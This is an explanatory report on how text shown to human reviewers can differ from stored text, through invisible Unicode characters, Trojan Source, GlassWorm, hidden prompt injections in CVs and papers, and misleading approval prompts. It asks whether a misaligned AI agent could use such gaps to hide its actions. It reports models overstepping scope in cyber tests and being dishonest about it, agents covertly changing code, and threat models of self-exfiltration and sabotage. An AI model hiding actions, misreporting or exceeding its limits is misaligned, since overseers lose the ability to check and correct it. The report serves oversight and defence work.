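# Could a misaligned AI model hide its actions from human reviewers as attackers hide text?

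## What a reviewer sees and what the computer stores

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. People oversee agents mostly by reading text on a screen, such as the command an agent wants to run, the code it has changed, or its report of what it did. Several layers of software produce that text, and it can differ from what the computer has stored. Attackers have long used this difference to hide text from people while machines still process it. If an AI model with aims of its own could hide its actions in the same way, human approval would lose much of its value, because people would be approving something other than what the agent does.

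A reviewer here is a person who approves an agent's actions beforehand or checks them afterwards, such as a developer who clicks "allow" or an analyst who goes through the logs a week later. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not approve. These aims can be modest. For example, a coding agent is misaligned if it has learned to get tests to pass by any means, and so weakens the tests when it should repair the program, which an honest account of its actions would expose.

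Much of what researchers know about hidden text comes from work on prompt injection. An outside attacker places instructions in material that an AI model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. In these cases the attacker, rather than the model, has something to hide, and the model may have no unwanted aims.

### From bytes to shapes

The raw record is the exact characters or events that a system stored or received. The rendered view is what a person sees on screen after software interprets the raw record.

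A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses for text, gives each character its own number, called a code point. Capital A has code point 65, and á has 225. An encoding is a rule for turning code points into bytes and back. UTF-8, the most common encoding on the web, uses one byte for each basic Latin letter, two for characters in several other alphabets, and three or four for everything else, according to *Character encodings*, an introduction from the web standards body W3C. *UTF-8, UTF-16, UTF-32 & BOM*, a guide from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains Unicode, states that turning any text into UTF-8 and back returns exactly the same text.

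The last stage is drawing. A font supplies shapes, called glyphs, and software picks a glyph for each code point or group of code points. The match is loose. A Vietnamese reader sees ề as one letter, but the computer may hold it as a plain e followed by two separate accents. Emoji stretch the relation further. One of W3C's examples is a picture of a family with a man, a woman and a boy. Unicode can express it as three figures with an invisible character, the zero width joiner, between each pair:

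| Stored character | Visible by itself? | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Yes | 4 |
| Zero width joiner | No | 3 |
| Woman | Yes | 4 |
| Zero width joiner | No | 3 |
| Boy | Yes | 4 |

The reader sees one picture, but the raw record holds five code points, which take 18 bytes (or 16 in UTF-16, another common encoding). Moving the cursor through the text will not reveal the parts, because editing software should treat the whole sequence as a single unit. Unicode also has a single code point for "family", which takes four bytes. The two may look alike on some screens, but a program that searches for one will not find the other.

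The family emoji works as its designers intended and involves no deception, but it shows that a person cannot tell from the picture what the computer has stored. Software changes what a reader gets at several points on the way to the screen.

Software may misread a file's bytes. In October 2024, *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, offered readers a harmless file that was supposed to show a pair of square brackets with nothing between them. A small program that lists characters by name found 14 in the file, the two brackets and twelve invisible characters. In the comments, readers reported different results from the same file. Chrome on a Mac showed the empty brackets, and Safari on a Mac showed two brackets of slightly different height. Chrome on Windows filled the space between the brackets with accented letters and boxes because, as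 one commenter explained, the software had used the wrong encoding. What a reviewer sees therefore depends on the reviewer's machine, and an investigator who later opens the same file elsewhere may see something else.

Software may also not display some characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* sets out what a program should do with a character it cannot draw. For most characters, the program should show a substitute, often an empty box, so that the reader knows something is missing. It should show the various kinds of spaces as blank space. For "default ignorable" characters, such as the zero width joiner, it should show nothing, not even a gap. In this report, an invisible character is any code point that normally produces no mark on the screen.

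Computers store text in languages such as Arabic and Hebrew in what the Unicode Consortium calls logical order, and software works out a different order for display because the scripts run from right to left. Numbers inside a Hebrew sentence still run from left to right, so a single line can change direction several times. Trojan Source's *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* points out that compilers follow the stored order, so a person reviewing program code can see a different order from the one the compiler uses. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, writes in *Unicode* (2025) that a human reviewer will typically miss a change of direction that a compiler follows. He gives no measurements, but his judgement follows fairly directly from the fact that the marks that change direction are invisible.

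Restyling is mostly cosmetic, but it can remove distinctions that the record contains. *Unicode Emoji* (Davis and Holbrook, 2025), the emoji standard, encourages manufacturers to draw families as generic silhouettes. A phone that follows this advice shows the man, woman and boy in the table above as outlines of two adults and a child, so the reader cannot tell which figures the sender chose. A phone that lacks the combined picture ignores the joiners and shows three separate people. Davis and Holbrook note that the user then gets no indication that the three belonged together.

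The programs that display text also change what a reviewer sees. Programs that interpret formatting show a heading or a link's label in place of the code that produced it. Many programs collapse long output behind a link, cut a line at the edge of a window, or show only the beginning of a file. This shortening, which has nothing to do with Unicode, is probably the most familiar difference between stored and displayed text for people who supervise agents, because agents produce far more text than fits on a screen.

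An AI agent usually reads stored characters rather than screenshots. Software splits these characters into numbered pieces, called tokens, for the model. The agent also writes its output as characters, and a human reviewer sees the shapes that the computer draws from them.

### Why invisible characters exist

Invisible characters make text harder to review, but several writing systems need them. In Arabic script, letters join their neighbours as in handwriting, and Persian spelling sometimes requires two letters to stay apart inside a word. The zero width non-joiner separates them without adding a space. ESCWA, a United Nations commission for Western Asia, quotes the Unicode Standard's examples of its use: the Persian plural suffix, some Persian proper names, and the vowels of Ottoman Turkish. The character's name in Iran's national character standard is "pseudo space".

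*Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, describes many more uses. In the scripts of India, joiners and non-joiners select between forms of a consonant. Thai, Khmer and Burmese do not put visible spaces between words, so an invisible space can mark where a line may break. A soft hyphen marks where a long word may break, and appears only if the word is split there. In text that mixes Hebrew or Arabic with English, invisible marks set the reading direction where the automatic rules would get it wrong.

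For this reason sanitization, which means removing, replacing or marking risky characters before anyone sees or uses a text, cannot simply delete every invisible character. That would split a family emoji into three people and misspell Persian words. An invisible character in an agent's output is also weak evidence that the agent is hiding something, because an agent that writes a message with an emoji or translates a letter into Persian will produce invisible characters in its ordinary work.

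The choice to show nothing was deliberate, because a reader whose program does not support a detail of Persian typography is better off with slightly wrong letter shapes than with a row of boxes. The policy is based on the assumption that an ignorable character carries no message of its own, which is no longer a safe assumption. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* warns that some invisible characters, originally used to mark the language of a text, can now be used for prompt injection. In the comments on the Language Log post, Mark Liberman argued that browsers would do better to show such characters as gibberish.

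People who maintain the standard have since moved in that direction. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes a rule broader than its title suggests. When an invisible character stands where it can serve no purpose, software should show the substitute for a missing glyph, because such misplaced characters "can hide information from users". The joiners in a family emoji and the non-joiner in a Persian plural would stay invisible. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0* reports revisions to the passages of the standard that the proposal concerned, and announced the release for September 15, 2026. Even a rule in the standard takes effect only when the makers of browsers, editors and terminals build it into their products, so for some time a reviewer cannot assume that a line that looks normal contains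 no hidden text.

### Where reviewers meet an agent's text

Reviewers meet agents in a handful of places, and these differ in how far they stand from the raw record.

The reviewer's closest view of what the computer stores is often the approval prompt, the message in which an agent's software asks a person to allow an action. A typical prompt shows a command and buttons to approve or reject it. If the software copies the command from the same data it will execute, the reviewer sees a rendering of the actual command. Some prompts also include an explanation, which the agent may have written. The command and the explanation can appear in the same box, although they deserve different degrees of trust.

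Code reviewers look at a display of the lines an agent has added and removed, usually in colour and with the unchanged parts of the file collapsed. The display is a rendered view of the code that will later run. The reviewer generally has more time than at an approval prompt, but also much more to read.

The transcript is the stored sequence of an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. It is the fullest of these sources, and people turn to it when something has gone wrong. However, they read it through a viewer that folds and restyles the text. A transcript also mixes tool results, which the surrounding software recorded, with the agent's own words about those results. Only the tool results give a reviewer something to check the agent against.

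At the end of a task, an agent usually writes a short summary of what it did, and a busy reviewer may read nothing else. The summary is part of the agent's account, which covers any description the agent gives of what it is doing or has done. A summary has to leave out nearly everything, so it can be accurate and still omit what the reviewer would have wanted to know.

### Three ways to be misinformed

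Suppose someone asks an agent to remove duplicate photographs from a folder. The agent prepares a command, its software shows an approval prompt, the person clicks "allow", and the agent reports that it has finished. There are three different ways the person can end up with a wrong belief about what happened.

Some text is stored but never reaches the reviewer's screen. For example, a command may name two folders when the approval prompt is too narrow to show the second, so the reviewer approves the command without seeing all of it. Invisible characters, folded output and truncated lines also hide text this way. Because the raw record is complete, someone can find the hidden text mechanically by inspecting the record directly, as the Language Log program did with its brackets.

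**The text is on the screen, but a person cannot read it.** The prompt shows the full command, a dense line of symbols that the owner of the photographs cannot follow. Lookalike characters, which resemble other characters but have different code points, have the same effect on an expert, because two folder names can appear identical when one contains a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Length can also have this effect, since nobody reads four thousand lines of log with the attention they give to forty. The reader needs a translation of the command, a warning about the lookalike characters or a shorter log. Restoring hidden text does not help in these cases, because all the text is already visible.

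**The agent's account is false or incomplete.** The person skips the command and reads the agent's closing message, which says that it removed 40 duplicates. The agent also removed three originals. The message is in plain English with no hidden characters, so even inspecting it byte by byte would not expose the error. To find it, the person has to compare the message with something the agent did not write, such as the operating system's record of deleted files.

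A reviewer can lack a fact because of missing text, where the agent's output contained the fact but the display didn't show it, or because of an incomplete account, where the agent never stated it. Even a perfect display would not fix an incomplete account.

This division doesn't depend on intent. The narrow prompt in the example is bad design, the unreadable command may be the normal way to do the job, and an honest agent can miscount. A misaligned model could in principle benefit from any of the three. Keeping text off a screen requires some understanding of how a particular piece of software draws characters, while giving a false account requires only an ordinary sentence and a reviewer willing to trust it.

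## How attackers have hidden text from human reviewers

Before AI agents were in common use, programmers had learned that the text on a screen can be misleading. For years, attackers had disguised programs attached to emails as harmless documents, using invisible characters that change the reading direction of text. In 2021, two computer scientists at the University of Cambridge used the same characters in program code.

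### Trojan Source

In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson wrote small demonstration programs in twelve languages, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python. To a reviewer, each looked like ordinary code that would print nothing. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, followed the stored order of the characters and produced a program that printed a message. Invisible text-direction marks had made comments, which compilers ignore, look like working code, and working code look like comments. A second version of the attack, which worked in ten of the twelve languages, used lookalike letters to make two different parts of a program appear to have the same name.

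The demonstration mattered because many open-source projects accept code from strangers and rely on people to read it first. Boucher and Anderson acknowledged that an alert reviewer might notice odd colouring in an editor, or a cursor that jumped about on the line, but they expected most developers to miss both. This is a reasonable guess, but they tested eight code editors and three code-hosting websites, not whether reviewers would notice these signs.

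Starting on July 25, 2021, the two researchers warned 19 companies and organisations and gave them 99 days to prepare before publication. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a patch. Some tended to close the report immediately because it did not resemble a kind of flaw they already knew. The researchers finally turned to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE. MITRE issued two entries, CVE-2021-42574 for reordered text and CVE-2021-42694 for lookalike characters, and filed both against the Unicode specification rather than any product.

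Boucher and Anderson preferred that compilers reject direction marks in source code, or at least any mark whose effect could extend beyond the comment or quoted text containing it. In the meantime, they suggested, automated build systems could scan for the marks, and editors and code-hosting sites could display them. GitHub, Visual Studio Code and the Rust and GCC compilers were among the tools that added warnings or errors. The Java team declined because it considered the problem one for code editors to fix. The makers of AI agents later had a similar disagreement with researchers over who should protect the reviewer.

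To help check whether anyone had already used the trick, GitHub also searched more than a billion commits (recorded sets of changes to code) from January to mid-October 2021, and found 7,444 matches. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of the results to be false positives, and suspected that software had inserted most of those marks by mistake. The rest included an example inside a security tool, some code that somebody had deliberately made hard to read, and public experiments by recipients of the confidential warning. None of the examples they describe was an attempt to slip a flaw past a project's reviewers, so as of 2021 there was little sign that anyone had exploited the weakness.

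### GlassWorm

By 2025 criminals were hiding entire programs in invisible characters. In March the security company Aikido found such programs in packages on npm, a library of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. In October Aikido found the same technique in add-ons for code editors on the Open VSX marketplace. Koi Security, another security company, named the campaign GlassWorm.

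In *The Return of the Invisible Threat*, Ilyas Makari of Aikido describes a developer who noticed new changes recorded under his own name in several of his GitHub repositories, where projects keep their code and its history. They looked like routine small features, tidying and bug fixes in the project's usual style, but the committer's email address was missing. Each set of changes also ended with the same line of code, which appeared to process an empty piece of text. That text contained a hidden program, which the computer extracted and ran.

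According to Makari, neither GitHub's website nor Visual Studio Code showed any sign of the hidden program. Both had added warnings after Trojan Source, but those covered direction marks and, in Visual Studio Code, lookalike characters. GlassWorm used other invisible characters, which the warnings did not cover.

The attackers still could not hide everything. Invisible characters do nothing in a program until other code reads them, and in GlassWorm that code was visible at the end of the file. This helped expose the campaign, because Aikido could search GitHub for the visible code and find more victims. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) reports that such a search returned at least 151 repositories in March 2026. Makari considers this an undercount because many affected repositories had already disappeared. He also suspects that AI wrote the realistic cover changes, since producing so many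 by hand would be impractical, though he allows that the attackers may have adapted earlier commits.

GlassWorm is weaker evidence about human review than it first appears, because sources differ on how the attackers got their code into projects. Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* describes attackers submitting what look like small fixes, which suggests that project maintainers read and accepted the changes. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) instead describes attackers using stolen credentials to force malicious code into the main versions of more than 300 repositories. If most of the attacks worked this way, nobody approved the changes, and the invisible text only had to keep the owners from noticing them afterwards. The group also spread malware through ordinary installation scripts, so its total number of victims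 does not measure how well invisible text worked.

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Scientific American that it would be shortsighted to blame maintainers. He thinks a person looking at such code has no chance of spotting the extra information, and that the security tools failed. That seems right for the hidden program, but less clearly so for the visible line that unpacked it, which an experienced reviewer could have questioned.

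The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, removed the malicious add-ons and revoked the access tokens that attackers had used. It disputed two parts of Koi Security's account in its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). It argued that GlassWorm was not a true worm, because the malware stole credentials but did not spread by itself, and that bots had inflated the reported 35,800 downloads. The foundation considered the incident closed as of October 21, 2025. Ten days later, Aikido reported that the attackers had moved to GitHub.

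Open VSX had relied mainly on removing bad add-ons after someone reported them. In *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*, the Eclipse Foundation concedes that this does not scale and plans automated checks before publication, with human review for difficult cases. On May 26, 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut off the channels the attackers used to control infected machines. But in October, Boychenko (2026) reported two more malicious add-ons in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, both part of a GlassWorm-linked group with thousands of installs.

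### Messages for an AI reader

Trojan Source grew out of the researchers' earlier use of hidden characters to break translation systems and filters for abusive content, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* recounts. Language models make such attacks much easier. An attacker can write an instruction in plain English and hide it from people by using white type on a white page. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, thinks the first example dates from early 2023, when Mark Riedl convinced Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was an expert on time travel.

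Job applicants and ordinary businesses now hide text too. Search Engine Journal (2026) describes a study by Mohan Zhang and colleagues of 196,682 real CVs, about 1% of which contained text hidden from recruiters and aimed at screening software. More than 90% of those CVs used blocks of keywords, rather than instructions to the software, to make the applicant look like a better match. Microsoft's security researchers found a different version on company websites. A button offered visitors an AI summary of the page, but the assistant also received an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 60 days.

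In July 2026 a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion containing instructions, in tiny white text, for any AI model processing it to agree with the filing. The court, reading the motion on paper, caught the hidden text because the pages had more white space than his earlier filings. He told reporters that he was auditing whether the court used AI. The judge sanctioned him, writing that the attempt's failure "does not excuse its impropriety".

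### Hidden instructions in peer review

Academic peer review offers better evidence, because researchers have followed up the incidents with experiments. Reviewers sometimes give a paper to a chatbot when they should be reading it themselves, and some authors began hiding instructions to the chatbot in their papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported on 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review), from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions to review them favourably. Human readers couldn't see the instructions, but they were in the extracted text that a chatbot received. Nair (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers*, writes that a reporter exposed one such line by selecting all the text in the document.

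Some researchers sympathised with the authors. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, whose first reaction was "that's brilliant", because reviewers who use AI are not playing fair either. One author defended the hidden text as a honeypot, a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. In his commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Zhicheng Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. A real trap could have told the model to refuse the review. Lin treats the practice as research misconduct and finds that publishers' policies on it are inconsistent.

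*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025) points out that Lin's analysis, the first systematic one, did not investigate how often the hidden text worked. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin have since run the largest test. A preliminary version, reported in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026), included 5,600 experiments on conference papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%.

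The final study appeared in Scientometrics in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the team ran 100 real papers through both chatbots and collected 42,000 outputs. Hidden text that asked for a positive review succeeded more than 98% of the time on both. The preliminary percentages come from a different set of experiments, so the higher figure is not evidence that the chatbots became easier to fool. Both versions measured what the chatbots wrote, but did not test whether a human reviewer would have noticed a problem and discarded the review, or whether any conference would have accepted a paper because of it.

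Torrielli and colleagues also tested hidden text as a defence, which they call an integrity probe. A conference organiser hides the probe in a paper to catch reviewers who break the rules by giving the paper to a chatbot. One kind of probe tells the chatbot to refuse to write the review, and it worked more than 98% of the time. Another tells the chatbot to put lookalike letters in the review, so that the organiser can later recognise machine-written text. ChatGPT inserted the letters in 94.27% of cases and Gemini in 88.17%.

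This last result bears more directly on misaligned models than anything else in the peer-review cases, because the chatbots produced text with a property that their users could not see. They were following an instruction, so the experiment shows that models can write such text on request but leaves open whether they would ever choose to.

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how organisers of two large machine-learning conferences used hidden text in 2026 to catch reviewers who used AI. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they placed it in every submitted paper. If a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot, the chatbot wrote a review containing telltale phrases. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, says it identified hundreds of reviewers who were using AI when they should not have been. The conference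 rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of its policy on AI in reviewing.

Hidden text therefore worked on hundreds of people outside a laboratory, who sent in reviews without noticing the phrases, or at least without understanding why they were there. The count does not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a chatbot and spotted the trap. The people who were fooled had also already decided to let a machine do some of their reading, and a reviewer trying to catch a misbehaving agent may be harder to fool.

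Careful reviewers found the hidden text at the other conference, NeurIPS. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers into Word documents, which made some of the text visible. He rejected the first paper because he blamed its authors for the hidden text, but withdrew the objection when he found hidden text in a second paper. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same text in all four papers she reviewed. Auer also objected to the practice itself, arguing that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the trust peer review depends on. Shah reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of AI-written reviews.

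### Approval prompts that mislead

Hidden instructions can distort a review, and if an AI model can take actions, they can also change what it does. In 2025 researchers used Google Calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's defences included asking users to confirm sensitive actions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also lists human approval as a defence against prompt injection. Human approval depends on an accurate approval prompt, and two security companies showed that an attacker could make it inaccurate.

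Checkmarx demonstrated an attack called "Lies-in-the-Loop", in which an outsider plants material that makes the approval prompt for a harmful action look harmless. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, the demonstrations involved Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Anthropic classed the report as informational. Microsoft closed it without a fix, saying the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Checkmarx answered that once an attacker controls the prompt, the human safeguard is "trivially easy to bypass". It recommended several layers of protection because it did not think any single fix would be enough.

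Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a flaw in six coding tools that let a malicious project direct an agent's edit to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer, in several cases behind a prompt that named only a harmless file. The six vendors responded very differently:

| Tool | Wiz's report in 2026 | Response by publication on July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | February 26 | Fixed on May 22 |
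| Amazon Q Developer | March 5 | Fixed on May 27 |
| Cursor | February 27 | Fixed by June 5 |
| Augment | February 12 and 14 | Acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Windsurf | March 2 | Acknowledged on June 23, no fix announced |
| Claude Code | February 14 | Rejected as outside the threat model |

Anthropic argued that Claude Code users must confirm that they trust a folder before they start work in it. If the folder is malicious and the user also approves the edit, Anthropic said, the case "falls outside of the Claude Code threat model", the set of dangers the product is meant to withstand. This position is coherent, because someone who declares a stranger's project trustworthy takes a risk that the software maker cannot remove entirely.

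Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information, and that a person shown the name of a harmless file cannot make a meaningful decision about a different file. Wiz called the disagreement a question of design philosophy and did not claim to have settled it, but noted that Google, Amazon and Cursor had treated the flaw as a vulnerability.

Wiz has the better argument about what an approval prompt is for, because a user who trusts a folder at the start of a session does not yet know which file a later edit will change. Anthropic's answer is about who is responsible when things go wrong, and the user may share the blame.

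Wiz found that recent versions of Claude Code warn users before such an edit. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before it received the report, as part of its own security work. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Wiz doesn't explain the difference in its article.

### How far case reports go

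Case reports are good evidence that people can be shown one thing while a machine receives another, and that attackers have used this outside the laboratory, but not of how often it works. Three cases came to light because Nikkei's reporter happened to select all the text, the Connecticut litigant left too much white space, and GlassWorm's attackers left an email field empty. Attacks that weren't exposed by such luck or mistakes may never have been reported. Failed attempts are also easy to miss, because a reviewer who deletes a strange-looking message rarely publishes an account of it. There may have been no attempts to exploit GhostApproval, since ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone had done so.

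Many of the reports also come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Aikido, Wiz and CrowdStrike all promote their detection products alongside their findings. This is a reason to be cautious about claims of scale, such as GlassWorm's disputed download count, but not to doubt that the attacks happened.

A more serious limit is that a person decided to hide the text in every one of these attacks. GhostApproval comes closest to an exception. In several of the tools, the agent correctly identified the sensitive file in its reasoning while the approval prompt named the harmless one, so the agent had information that the user needed but did not get. However, Wiz classed the problem as a user interface that misrepresents critical information, and reported no test of whether any agent meant to keep the user uninformed. Attacks designed by people cannot show whether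 a model would exploit such a gap without being told to.

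## How a misaligned model's position differs from an attacker's

An agent writes much of what its reviewers read. In the Lies-in-the-Loop demonstrations, an outsider made approval prompts misleading by planting material for the agent to read. The software that displayed those prompts would have shown the same text in the same way if the agent had written it for its own reasons. So a display that can mislead people when an outsider controls the agent can also mislead them when the agent itself is the adversary.

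This is hard to dispute, but it concerns only the display. Whether a misaligned model would mislead anyone this way depends on its ability, opportunity and motive.

### Ability, opportunity and motive

A model must be able to write text that misleads a person without revealing the deception elsewhere, for example in its reasoning. The chatbots in the peer-review experiments could write lookalike letters on request, but keeping the deception secret is a separate skill. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the ability of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to do one task while hiding another as low in absolute terms. Experiments on how models handle invisible characters are relevant to the skill of writing misleading text, and developers' tests with secret tasks are relevant to secrecy.

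A misaligned model has an opportunity to hide its actions wherever a reviewer relies on text that the model controls. Anthropic's staff give Mythos Preview work that lasts hours or days, some of it without frequent human contact, and the company does not think limits on the model's access are enough to rule out any of the harms it considers. These staff usually review the model's work, partly because they know its common mistakes, such as overstating research results. How much this review would catch depends on how closely people check in practice, so studies of human reviewers are the relevant evidence.

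The attacks on record are least informative about motive, because people supplied it. A misaligned model would need an aim that honest reporting would put at risk, and recent incidents suggest where one might come from. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three similar ones partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

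A model that oversteps but reports it openly gives reviewers the information they need, so overstepping alone isn't evidence of hiding. That evidence comes from other sources. For example, in simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, agents covertly changed code. Anthropic's monitoring also found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its overreach, or tried to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs.

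All three conditions also have to hold at once. Anthropic suspects that some misbehaviour appears only in unusual situations. Such misbehaviour could do much harm only if the situation coincided with a good opportunity, which Anthropic expects to be rare but possible.

### Why a model has less use for hidden text

A prompt-injection attacker needs a machine to read an instruction that a person will miss, and can achieve this with invisible characters or white text on a white background. A model hiding an action from its overseers usually doesn't need to get a message to another machine, so it only has to keep people from finding out about the action.

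Where programs also read the raw record, invisible characters would make the model's actions harder to hide. They belong to a known set of code points, so a program can find them in a stored transcript, even months later.

Developers already search their records on a scale that no group of human reviewers could manage. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. AI agents first searched Anthropic's records for relevant transcripts and collected about 141,000, but missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents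 that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Like web addresses, invisible characters are patterns that a program can match.

A false or incomplete account has no such pattern, so detecting it requires comparing the account with what happened. Anthropic automates part of this comparison for code by having a Claude model check, among other things, whether a proposed change's effects match its stated purpose. Even so, on incentives alone, a misaligned model has more reason to give a false or incomplete account than to use invisible characters.

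This argument against transfer is good, but it holds only if some program reads the raw record. A large AI developer may have several such programs. A person running a coding agent on a laptop may have only the approval prompt and, as in the GlassWorm attacks, a display that gives no sign of hidden text.

Reviewers can also miss a violation when the record is complete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user forbade. A full log reveals this only to reviewers willing to reconstruct the sequence. Suppose a user lets an agent read a customer list and email suppliers, but forbids it to share customer details. If the agent reads the list and then emails those details to a supplier, each step looks acceptable in the log, and a reviewer finds the breach only by connecting the two.

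Finally, a model's output might sometimes have a machine reader as well as a human one. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model leaves weaknesses in code that later models would find more easily than people would. In that case, the model's position would be much closer to an attacker's.

### The two positions side by side

| | Prompt-injection attacker | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | An outsider, in material the agent will read | The agent, in its commands, code, messages and reports |
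| Intended reader | The AI model, while people overlook the text | Usually the reviewer, who gets a misleading account |
| Knowledge of the reviewer's software | Can install the product and experiment with it | Mostly what it learned in training or meets during its task |
| Number of attempts | Many, and failures cost little | Possibly many, but a failure may lead to an investigation |
| What the system logs | The planted text, but not the attacker's preparations | Usually the agent's messages, tool calls and results, and often its reasoning |

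An attacker's clearest advantage over a misaligned model is knowledge of the reviewer's software. Boucher and Anderson, and later Wiz, could try their attacks on real products before publishing. An agent sees its instructions and the results of its tools during a task, but usually not the reviewer's screen. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its automated monitors. It knows they have weaknesses, but thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit them because the model has no information about them and no feedback to learn from. The company concedes that this relies significantly on security by obscurity. Obscurity offers less protection to a popular coding tool, since its documentation and much of the research on its flaws are public.

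The number of attempts is harder to judge. Many copies of a model may run at once, which gives a misaligned model many opportunities and its overseers many chances to catch it. Anthropic expects that if Mythos Preview tried to cause serious harm once, it would probably try again, and supports this with a short calculation. Suppose a model attacks with probability p at each of n independent opportunities. Its chance of attacking exactly once is np(1 − p)^(n−1), which is highest when p = 1/n. That maximum is about 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as n grows. So with three or more opportunities, a model is more likely to attack never or at least twice than exactly once.

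The calculation doesn't quite establish what Anthropic concludes from it, because it groups models that never attack with models that attack repeatedly. At the same rate, and with many opportunities, a model has about a 37% chance of never attacking and about a 26% chance of attacking more than once. If it attacks at all, the chance that it attacks again is therefore about 42%. A model would have to be somewhat more inclined to attack for repetition to be more likely than not. Anthropic's wider point, that one detected attempt can lead investigators to others, doesn't depend on the calculation, but the company has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model.

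Logging helps overseers more against a misaligned model than against an outside attacker, because the attacker can use a private computer to plan an attack, while an agent does most of its work inside a system that someone else records. Anthropic logs everything its models do during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and most of what they do in evaluations, so it can investigate later if nobody has tampered with the logs. The recorded reasoning is less reliable than the recorded actions, because models often leave important considerations out of it.

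### The model as an insider

Security specialists have long distinguished outsiders, who must break in, from insiders, who have legitimate access. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* warned that some workplace agents might turn against the organisations using them, but advised companies to treat AI as a teammate rather than a threat. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took the comparison further in October 2026.

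In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat every advanced model as an insider risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and because nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. He doesn't assume that models are malicious. He sets aside the problem of giving models the right aims and asks what a company can do without solving it.

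Nadella proposes keeping authority and evidence outside the model. Controls on what a model can access should not depend on the model, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Every meaningful action should leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", so that people can work out how an outcome arose without relying on the model's account. He also thinks it is unsafe for a single model to control both a system's behaviour and the evidence people need to judge it. He thinks using models to check one another is useful but can leave a company with one opaque system monitoring another.

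This directly addresses the problem of the false account, since nobody would have to rely on the agent's summary. It does less about what reviewers see on screen, because a tamper-proof record can still look wrong in the viewer they use. The "human readable" requirement is also hard to meet when the record runs to thousands of lines. Nadella sets out principles but doesn't test them.

In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) compares AI agents to bank employees. A brilliant analyst is not automatically allowed to sign for the treasury account, because ability does not confer authority, and the bank keeps an audited register of who is authorized to do what. He thinks few companies have such a register for their agents.

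Anthropic's April 2026 risk update applies a similar idea to the company's own offices. It considers a model with powerful access inside an organisation that uses this access to tamper with systems or decisions, and describes six ways this could lead to serious harm later:

- The model does poor work on safety research, across many tasks.
- It undermines a few important experiments or systems.
- It leaves weaknesses in code that future misaligned models could use.
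- It corrupts the training data of its successors.
- It copies itself to outside computers and operates there.
- It runs an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company.

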